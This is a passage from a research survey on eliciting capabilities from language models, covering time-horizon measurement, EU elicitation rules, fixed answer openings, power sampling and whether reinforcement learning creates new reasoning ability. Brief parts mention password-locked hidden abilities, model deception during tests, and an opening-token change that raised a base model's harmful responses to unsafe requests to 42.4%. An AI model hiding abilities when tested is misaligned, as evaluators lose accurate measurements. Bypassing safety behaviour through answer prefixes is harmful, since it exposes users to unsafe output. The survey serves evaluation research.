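ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The check did not measure how much the models' results would change with better elicitation.

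Existing tests are also becoming too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. AISI had the same problem in cybersecurity, where it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Without this limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate what the best ones can do.

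### What the EU Code of Practice asks

Elicitation has also become a matter of regulation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can meet their obligations under the European Union's AI Act, and its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Developers don't have to sign the code, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show they comply with the Act in other ways. The obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

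According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during a test. Elicitation must also match what people who might misuse the model could achieve and how the developer expects customers to use it. The appendix's examples include more computation at answer time, harnesses, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

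These requirements help define *E*, the set of set-ups that count in the formula for the elicitation gap. A test that uses only a chat window would be inadequate for a model that customers will run as an agent with a command line. If a criminal group could afford 50 million tokens per attempt, a test that stops at one million would not match the group's abilities.

The Future of Life Institute also looked at what companies report, such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But an evaluation that meets a state-of-the-art standard at release can soon need repeating, because scores can rise without any change to the model. OpenAI's two settings, for example, nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

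## How much reasoning a base model shows without further training

In the password-lock experiments, a few training examples brought out a model's hidden abilities. But training changes the weights, so it can't cleanly separate what a base model already has from what the training adds. Prompts and sampling methods don't change the weights, so if a base model reasons well after a small change to either, most of what it needed must already have been in the weights.

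### Turning a base model into an assistant

GPT-3 responded to a request about the moon landing with more requests, and tuning fixed this. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined what such tuning changes. They had a tuned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, answer 1,000 requests. For each token in its answers, they gave the base version the preceding text and checked how it ranked that token. The token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the differences were in words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and differences became rarer later in an answer.

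This comparison favours the base model, which always had the tuned model's text to continue and might never have started a proper answer on its own. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested base models with a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three examples in the polite, organised style of a chatbot. Language models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a plain template and 4.33 with the prompt, close to the tuned version's 4.47. Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with the prompt, higher than its official tuned version's 4.44.

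*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried the same prompt on more base models, using a test with two-turn conversations. The models did fairly well on the first turn, but only Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, both from the original study, matched their tuned versions. Scores were much worse on the second turn, possibly because the prompt had no examples of longer conversations. A prompt can supply much of an assistant's manner, but these ratings are weak evidence about reasoning. The open models that Lin and colleagues tested were weak at mathematics and programming with or without tuning.

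### Trying other first tokens

A base model may fail at a reasoning problem because it answers immediately. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave Google's PaLM-2 questions with no examples and no instruction to reason. They had the model start an answer from each of its ten most likely first tokens, rather than only the top one, and continue each by always taking the most likely next token.

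In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and the buyer wants 16. The model's default answer was $60, and several alternative paths gave the same answer. The path that began with the tenth most likely first token, "We", worked through the prices and reached the correct answer, $64. A majority vote would not have chosen it. Wang and Zhou instead selected a path by the model's confidence in its final answer, which they measured as the difference in probability between the most likely and second most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The difference was 0.03 for the default answer and 0.99 for the correct one.

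This raised PaLM-2's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 34.8% to 63.2%, while its instruction-tuned version scored 67.8%. Accuracy depended heavily on the rule for selecting a path. On the first 100 problems, choosing the path with the highest total probability gave 37%, below the default method's 44%, while choosing by confidence in the answer gave 72%.

The search worked best when a solution needed only one or two steps. When the model had to track whether a coin was heads up, accuracy was 94% with two possible flips and 55% with four, barely better than guessing. The search shows that PaLM-2 could produce some reasoning unprompted, but a step-by-step instruction was more effective on GSM8K, reaching 75.1% with a single answer.

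### Sampling by the probability of the whole answer

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, looked for good reasoning throughout an answer, not just at its start. Their method, power sampling, makes likely answers more likely still:

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability the base model gives a complete answer *x*, and α is a number greater than 1. With α = 4, the setting used most often, an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

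Low temperature, a common setting, also favours likely text, but it applies the power to one token at a time, so the results can differ. Suppose an answer begins with A or B. A has only one continuation, and that complete answer has a probability of 40%. B has two continuations, and each of those complete answers has a probability of 30%.

| Method | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---:|---:|
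| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 60% |
| Low temperature, power of 4 | 16% | 84% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 61% | 39% |

Low temperature favours B, the likelier first token, while power sampling favours A because it leads to the likeliest complete answer. Karan and Du argue that power sampling helps with reasoning, where a likely token can leave the model with only poor ways to continue.

Nobody can calculate the sum in the formula, because it covers every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which compares two answers at a time:

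1. The model writes a draft.
2. The program picks a random position in the draft, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version or goes back to the old one, depending on their probabilities.

If the model writes the new ending by ordinary sampling, the chance of keeping it is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{p(\text{new})}{p(\text{old})}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right)$$

The exponent is α − 1 because ordinary sampling already produces likely endings more often. With α = 4, the program always keeps a new version that is more likely than the current one, and if the new version is half as likely, the program keeps it one time in eight. Karan and Du had the model write the new endings at low temperature, which requires an extra correction. Their program built each answer in blocks of 192 tokens, attempted ten rewrites per block, and generated about nine times as many tokens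 as ordinary sampling does.

Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 problems from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% the model reached after reinforcement learning on similar problems. But low temperature alone gave 69.0%, so most of the gain did not require power sampling. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the reinforcement-trained model, which had trained only on mathematics.

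Later work made power sampling faster but its benefits less certain. *Power-SMC* (2026) reached comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the original sampler on the harder AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. The sampler scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.3% for always choosing the most likely token. On 90 older problems, it did no better than ordinary sampling.

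In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained models to match the power distribution more closely than the samplers do. The gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They conclude that power sampling helps by finding answers that are already likely under the base model, and that matching the distribution exactly has little value. However, *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) found that power sampling could lower the accuracy of a majority vote by up to 18.5 points, because it concentrated on a few lines of reasoning.

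According to *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain how to continue. If so, a change at the right point might achieve much of the same effect with far less computation.

### Two fixed tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, changed only the start of the answer. They had noticed that the open base model Olmo-3-7B began 50% of its correct answers on MATH-500 with a period and a blank line, but only 14% of its incorrect ones. To study the effect of the opening, they split the probability of an answer in two:

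$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *c* is the opening and *y* is the rest of the answer. A model may reason well after a certain opening, which *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) describes, but rarely choose that opening, so *p*(*c* | *x*) is small. The researchers supplied the opening and let the model write the rest.

They searched for good openings without using an answer key. A program collected 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was already likely to write. The model then answered 30 training problems 16 times with each opening, and the program measured how much the final answers varied, using their entropy:

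$$H = -\sum_a \hat{p}(a) \log_2 \hat{p}(a)$$

In this formula, *p̂*(*a*) is the share of attempts that gave answer *a*. The entropy is 0 if all 16 attempts agree and 1 if they split evenly between two answers. The program chose the opening with the lowest average entropy. This rule worked well here, although attempts can agree on a wrong answer. For Olmo it chose a period, a blank line and "Okay", which scored within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings on MATH-500. For Qwen3-14B it chose "Alright" and a comma.

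The researchers used the same opening for every problem, and compared the results with versions of the models that had gone through reinforcement learning (RL):

| Test | Olmo, no fixed opening | Olmo, fixed opening | Olmo after RL | Qwen, no fixed opening | Qwen, fixed opening | Qwen after RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 42% | 78% | 75% | 72% | 87% | 87% |
| GSM8K | 45% | 86% | 61% | 84% | 95% | 95% |
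| AIME 2024 | 12% | 23% | 35% | 10% | 30% | 27% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50% | 70% | 69% | 86% | 83% | 89% |

The opening closed the gap to reinforcement learning on most of these tests. On AIME, however, it gave Olmo only about half the gain, so it doesn't explain everything that training adds on harder problems. Even without a fixed opening, Olmo solved 94% of the MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so the opening mainly made correct solutions more frequent.

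In one problem, 834 students make up two thirds of a school. When Olmo began with "Answer", it immediately gave the wrong total, 1,002. When it began with "Okay", it worked through the problem in 335 tokens and gave the correct total, 1,251.

Reinforcement learning also made the chosen openings more common. The probability of Olmo's opening rose from 14% to 65%, and that of Qwen's rose from 4% to 58%. Wang and colleagues then had either the base or the reinforcement-trained version of Olmo start each answer and the other version finish it. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued the reinforcement-trained model's openings. The reinforcement-trained model scored only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, hardly better than the base model alone.

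### Ruling out length

The "Okay" opening lengthened Olmo's average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, so the gain might have come just from more computation. Two comparisons are evidence against this. Some other openings produced responses about twice as long as "Okay" did, yet scored lower than no fixed opening. And when all responses were cut off at the same length before scoring, "Okay" was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upward, and matched the reinforcement-trained model with about half as many tokens.

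Repeated attempts used extra computation less efficiently than a single answer that began with "Okay". Olmo needed a majority vote among nine ordinary answers, which together used 6.7 times as many tokens, to reach the same accuracy.

The opening also had to come early to help. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at the start of a later paragraph lowered accuracy to 23–30%. By then, the model was usually already writing another kind of response.

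A more explicit instruction was not necessarily better. The researchers used the prompt optimiser GEPA to search for an opening, using correct answers to guide it. For Olmo, it found "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67%, compared with 78% for "Okay". They ran GEPA only once per model, so a longer search might have found a better opening.

### Chicken and duck duck goose

The word "Okay", which contains no advice about mathematics, opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the data for Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that uses a more selective mix of text. The traces are worked solutions that other models wrote, including hesitations and checks.

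To find out whether this association caused the effect, Wang and colleagues went back to the version of Olmo from before mid-training. They trained it on three versions of a mix of 10 billion tokens, keeping the order of the documents the same. One version was the original mix. In the renamed version, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In the redirected version, they also took a collection of short questions and answers and changed the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs to "Okay,". The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 when the answer began with a period, a blank line and the given word:

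| Opening word | Original mix | Renamed | Redirected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No fixed opening | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Okay | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| Chicken | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

A model trained on the original mix made up a problem about chicken nuggets when it had to start its response with "Chicken". A model trained on the renamed mix wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the given problem, though it still used "chicken" for the bird in ordinary sentences. After training on the redirected mix, starting with "Okay" made the model write a new question instead of solving the one in the prompt.

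Accuracy without a fixed opening also rose after both edits, for reasons the study does not establish, but by far less than accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening. The effect also held in longer training on the full mix of 100 billion tokens, where renaming raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 18.2% to 76.9%. Similar edits worked on SmolLM3-3B, another open model, although its scores were lower.

The same approach worked on an instruction in the prompt. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, throughout the training mix. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, slightly above the 14.9% for "Think step by step".

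A prompt can therefore work because it resembles the start of a certain kind of training document, whatever its words mean. This fits the Bayesian account of examples, in which a model infers the type of document from the text so far and continues it. The meaning of the words may still matter in some cases. "Think step by step" kept its effect after the phrase had disappeared from the mid-training data, perhaps because the model had learned the phrase earlier or because it responded to the meaning of the words.

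Even a change in punctuation can lead a base model to produce a different kind of document. In a safety test, Olmo gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests when its answer began with a space and "Okay,". When a period and a blank line replaced the space, the rate was 0.2%, and the model often began by considering what the user was asking for. The same change did not make the two Qwen base models safer, which is consistent with the effect depending on each model's training data.

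### Synthetic reasoning in the training data

A base model's training data can include text generated by other models. Olmo's mid-training data included reasoning traces from models such as QwQ, which had been trained to reason. The fixed opening may have led Olmo to imitate those models, so the results are not evidence that training on plain web text teaches a model to reason this well.

The opening already helped Olmo at the end of the main pretraining stage, and its advantage grew during mid-training. The typical continuation also changed, from "Okay, so I'm not sure" to "Okay, let's see".

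Other models gained much less from fixed openings. Llama-3.1-8B scored at most 2% with any opening Wang and colleagues tried. It reached 19% with four worked examples in the prompt, and adding a fixed opening only lowered its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote out solutions by default and gained only two or three points. The researchers suggest that these differences may reflect how much reasoning each model's training data contained, and in what form.

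The data edits can't show how much reasoning comes from ordinary text, because they changed the words that introduced the synthetic reasoning traces but left the traces in. A more direct test would train the same model without any synthetic reasoning and repeat the search for openings.

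## What reinforcement learning adds to what can be elicited

A fixed opening brought some base models close to versions trained with reinforcement learning. One explanation is that this training mainly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, a base model given enough attempts should solve nearly everything the trained model can. The other explanation is that the training creates abilities the base model didn't have.

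### What the reward can reinforce

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most of the studies in this debate use GRPO, which scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of answer *i*. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an *A* of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its *A* is +2.65. If all eight are wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the group.

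*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems beyond a model's current ability provide no training signal. It argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the training problems, can extend what the model can solve.

Rare successes also carry a risk, because the formula rewards them most strongly and some are lucky. In one geometry problem in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the model earned full reward by writing "40" without any reasoning. The paper sorted training problems by how many of eight attempts the base model got right. Training on problems it sometimes solved gave the largest gains, and training on those it failed all eight times gave the smallest. Leaving out these hardest problems worked better than training on everything.

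### Base models catch up at large *k*

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They used pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. With 32-billion-parameter models on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Even a trained model that started almost 30 points ahead on the AIME competition problems fell behind as *k* increased.

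Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. The average for one attempt rises from 26% to about 48%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the second. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in a training run that raised the single-attempt average (pass@1) on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

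They also found that the base model could solve almost all the AIME problems that the trained model solved. The base model gave the trained model's solutions about as much probability as the likelier of its own, although they checked this on only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes existing reasoning paths more frequent without adding new ones. Training still left plenty of room for improvement on problems the base model could already solve. With each of six training algorithms, the trained model's score on one attempt remained more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

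### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The main objection is that a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting the right one within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. A language model doesn't guess this way, but a large *k* gives flawed reasoning many chances to end in the right number.

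Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. A separate model with 8 billion parameters checked each chain of thought several times. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which were released after the base model's training data ended. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

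Lucky answers can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. On hard AIME problems, they found one in five of the six clear cases. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests. However, the programming comparisons started from models that had already had some post-training. The hand checks covered few problems, and Wen and colleagues checked many more but used a model that can make mistakes. On hard competition problems, ordinary pass@*k* probably overstates what a base model can do, but it is unclear by how much.

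### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* takes another approach, changing how a base model generates text and measuring how much of the gain from training each change recovers. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained with GRPO, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised accuracy on one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. The share of this gain that a method recovers is

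$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{method's score} - \text{base score}}{\text{trained score} - \text{base score}}$$

In the most successful method, both models read the text so far and each picks its most likely next token. If they agree, the base model samples the token as usual. If they disagree, the program inserts the trained model's choice, and both models continue from there.

| Method | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 | Gain recovered |
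|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% | – |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | 24.2% | none |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% | none |
| "Alright" as the opening | 13.2% | 35.0% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% | 100% |

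The models differed at only about 4% of token positions, so the base model generated the other 96%. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the same method recovered 87–107% of the gain in three pairs of models. Power sampling, which favours answers that are already likely under the base model, recovered 18–27% of the gain on MATH-500 and none on AIME.

A small share of tokens can still provide a lot of guidance. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each. Every choice also affected what the base model wrote next, and the responses grew to almost twice the base model's usual length. The result shows that the base model can carry out most of the reasoning if something else steers it at the right points, but not that it could find those choices itself.

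The useful choices were mostly ordinary changes of wording. Such changes made up about 75% of the replacements in successful responses to 19 problems that the base model had failed 16 times, while openings and reflective words made up less than 3%. The trained model used "Wait" almost six times per response, but inserting it by rule made the base model worse. In another test, all 282 responses with six or more forced insertions were wrong. "Wait" seems to help only when there is something to reconsider.

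### Why the opening mattered less

"Alright" recovered only 35% of the gain in this AIME experiment, while a fixed opening closed the whole gap for Qwen3-14B on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The difference can't be only because AIME problems are harder than MATH-500 problems and usually need more correct choices after the first word. This experiment also used a smaller model, which may make more mistakes after a good start, and a shorter limit of 8,192 tokens, which can cut off long reasoning. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

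### Combining accuracy and variety

Borrowing tokens also kept more of the base model's variety. Among 16 responses to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. In a larger run with hundreds of attempts per problem, the combination had the highest coverage:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Borrowed tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
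| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

Mixing whole responses did not have this effect. Using the trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest solved 61.45% of problems within 256 attempts. The advantage of borrowing tokens over the trained model has a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points. The advantage over the base model is less certain, since its interval just includes zero. Borrowing requires running both models for every token, so equal numbers of attempts don't use equal amounts of computation.

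These results complicate Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The trained model solved no more problems than its base at 256 attempts, yet its token choices helped the two models together solve more than it solved alone. Its pass@*k* curve therefore understates what it learned. But the base model might have found the same solutions with more attempts, so the test doesn't show that any of them were impossible for it.

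### Testing for new knowledge

A more direct method is to take problems that only the trained model seems to solve and give the base model more attempts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 sampled attempts at each. This was a fairly easy test, because the base model's average chance of solving them in one sampled attempt was 23.5%.

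They also looked inside a related model for changes that training had made and found the strongest in features linked to formatting, such as step breaks and mathematical notation. Adding these features to the base model recovered around 80% of the gain, but most of that gain came from putting answers in a form the scoring program could read. Longer training did improve the reasoning, with accuracy regardless of format rising from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps.

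Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, ran a stricter and much larger test, comparing 20 trained models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models they started from. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the change from reaching an answer before the token limit more or less often.
- *Reliability* is the change in how often a finished answer is right.
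- *Reach* is the change from solving problems that the starting model can't solve.

A problem counted towards reach only if the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Because eight attempts can miss a solvable problem by chance, Yang then subtracted the starting model's successes on problems that the trained model had failed in the same way. On physics problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the trained models had 128 successes of this kind and the starting models had 153.

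With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Raising the starting models' limit closed much of that gap. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the starting models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80% with a 64,000-token limit, above the trained models' 68% at 4,000. Where the starting model already finished nearly all its answers, reliability on physics improved in all 16 cases, by an average of 3.2 points. Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four physics and mathematics sets.

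Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. In the main group of 121, the starting model solved 87 with 56 more attempts, 22 were no longer solved by the trained model alone when Yang generated the answers again, and nine differed only in the form of the answer. The other three held up, as did two of the 23 problems outside the main group, for a total of five (3.5%).

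The starting models limit how far this result applies because they had already learned to write long chains of thought, often by training on the outputs of stronger models. Yue and colleagues found that this kind of training, called distillation, raised a model's pass@*k* curve well above the base model's, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add to Yang's starting models. The definition of reach is also strict because it excludes problems that the starting model never got right but did not always finish. Including them would make reach 6.7 points for one model, ProRL v2.

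### New solutions from familiar steps

The strongest case that reinforcement learning adds new ability comes from problems with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. Raising *p* from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing five steps from 0.24% to 16.8%. With 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 30% of the time would succeed about once in 29 billion attempts, while at 95% per step it would succeed more than a third of the time.

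In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented systems of algebra, including one based on knitting instructions and one on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations. Of the tasks that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable, defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on the newly solvable tasks was about 60%.

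Training on single steps also provides a learning signal when full problems are too hard. If each step succeeds 30% of the time, eight attempts at a five-step problem have only about a 2% chance of including a right answer, while eight attempts at a single step have a 94% chance.

Along with the gains, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had previously done well. Also, 128 failed attempts don't prove that a model couldn't do a task. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, but would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

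Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as an ability. Training makes a model more reliable at single steps it could already do, and over a 20-step problem the same improvement can turn a solution too rare to see in practice into a common one. Yue and colleagues' conclusion fits single steps better than long solutions, which could be too rare to appear in their tests of up to 1,024 attempts.

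### From elicitation to creation

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a distinction that depends on a limited budget for sampling, search and training. A model's "accessible support" is everything it can produce in practice within that budget. Training elicits a capability if it makes outputs already in the accessible support more likely, and creates one if it extends the support.

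They start from a common form of reinforcement learning that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The best solution has the form

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here *p*₀ is the original probability of response *y* to prompt *x*, *R* is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right answer is a thousand times less likely than a wrong one and its reward is one point higher. With β = 0.2, the right answer is still about seven times less likely after training, but with β = 0.1 it becomes 22 times more likely. A modest change in the penalty can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly. As with the prior in the Bayesian account of examples, a probability of zero stays at zero. The formula is only a guide, because some of the experiments above, including Wang and colleagues', left out the penalty.

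Li and Liu distinguish four regimes. They do not sort these particular experiments, but their criteria suggest the following placement:

| Regime | What happens | Results that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Training stabilises behaviour that is already likely | Consistent answer formats |
| Tail reweighting | Training makes rare successes common | The 29 GSM8K problems, most of the gains in reliability, and the crossover at large *k* |
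| Barrier-crossing discovery | Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps lead to solutions that ordinary sampling rarely completes | Long solutions built from separately trained steps |
| Unsupported | The model needs new information or a different learning process | Distillation, where it supplies reasoning the model could not produce |

The borrowed tokens fit tail reweighting best, because the base model solved about as many problems as the trained one when the base model had 256 attempts. Wang and colleagues' five-step tasks are near the border between tail reweighting and barrier-crossing discovery. Many look impossible with 128 attempts but might occasionally be solved with several thousand.

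Making rare correct answers more likely can still be very valuable, because many tasks have no reliable way to pick the right answer out of 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning uses a checker during training so that the model can do without one later. This addresses the third limit, that pretraining rewards likely text instead of correct text.

### What small open models leave unanswered

Nearly all this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming tasks. Wen and colleagues attribute the focus on such models to the high cost of training larger ones. The runs were also short. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, and the Qwen3-4B model in the AIME experiment was trained for 460. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained in larger runs would eventually overtake the base model. Work on ProRL, which trains models for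 much longer, has reported that they can.

AI companies train their leading models for far longer and don't disclose the details. To measure what reinforcement learning adds to these models, an outside researcher would need the versions from before and after that training, and a large number of checked attempts from both. Nobody has published these for a frontier model.

The type of training may matter as well as its scale. Most of the open experiments reward a single written answer, which favours raising the probability of answers the model could already produce but rarely did. Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment could give a model experience it would not generate alone, and Li and Liu name search, tools and interaction as ways to cross barriers. Models that train as agents, running code and responding to the results, could therefore gain more new ability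 than the models in these experiments did.

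## What can be proved about the reach of prompts

An experiment can test only some prompts, so if those fail, another might still work. A proof can cover every prompt of a certain kind, but only under assumptions about the model. Some theorems show that prompts can make a model do almost anything, and others show that they can't.

### More answer keys than prompts

One limit follows from counting the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so there are about 2¹⁵⁶⁰ possible 100-token prompts. A list of 2,000 yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys. If a model always responds to the same prompt in the same way, each prompt produces at most one key. Prompts of that length can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the keys, however large the model is.

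The counting argument no longer shows that some answer keys are out of reach if the model may get up to 80 of the 2,000 answers wrong. Each prompt then covers every key that differs from its output in at most 80 answers, so the prompts together might cover every possible key.

Real tasks may also avoid the limit because most of them can be described briefly. The question "Is this number prime?" determines the answers for 2,000 numbers in a few words, provided that the model can test for primes. Nearly all of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ keys look random and have no such short description, but few people would want a model to reproduce them. The limit does matter for arbitrary facts, such as which of 2,000 customers have paid their bills, because no wording can replace the list.

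*Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025) considers the simplest case, in which the prompt, the question and the answer are each one token. A vocabulary of *V* tokens allows *V* prompts but *V^V* ways to assign answers to questions, so with three tokens there are three prompts and 27 assignments. Ordinary one-token prompts therefore cannot select every assignment. Soft prompts, which consist of trained number vectors instead of ordinary tokens, avoid this limit. Petrov constructed a transformer in which a single soft token can select any of the assignments, because its numbers hold the whole table of answers.

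A trained model can also use some of the extra capacity of soft prompts. LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one-token prompts can produce at most 32,000 different continuations if the model always picks the most likely next token. By varying one soft token instead, Petrov found 46,812 different ten-token continuations.

### Transformers designed to obey a prompt

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head with suitable weights can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. Only the prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input, changes from one function to the next.

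The proof uses attention to interpolate between known values, much as a forecaster might estimate the temperature in a village from nearby weather stations. Each part of the prefix supplies a location *p*ₖ and the output *v*ₖ that the function should have there. For an input *x*, the head computes roughly

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x \cdot p_k}\, v_k}{\sum_k e^{\lambda\, x \cdot p_k}}$$

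The inputs and locations lie on a sphere, so a larger product *x* · *p*ₖ means the two points are closer. A large λ gives nearly all the weight to the closest locations. Greater accuracy requires more locations and so a longer prefix, but the model stays the same size. For functions that turn one sequence into another, the proof uses a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to the sequence's length.

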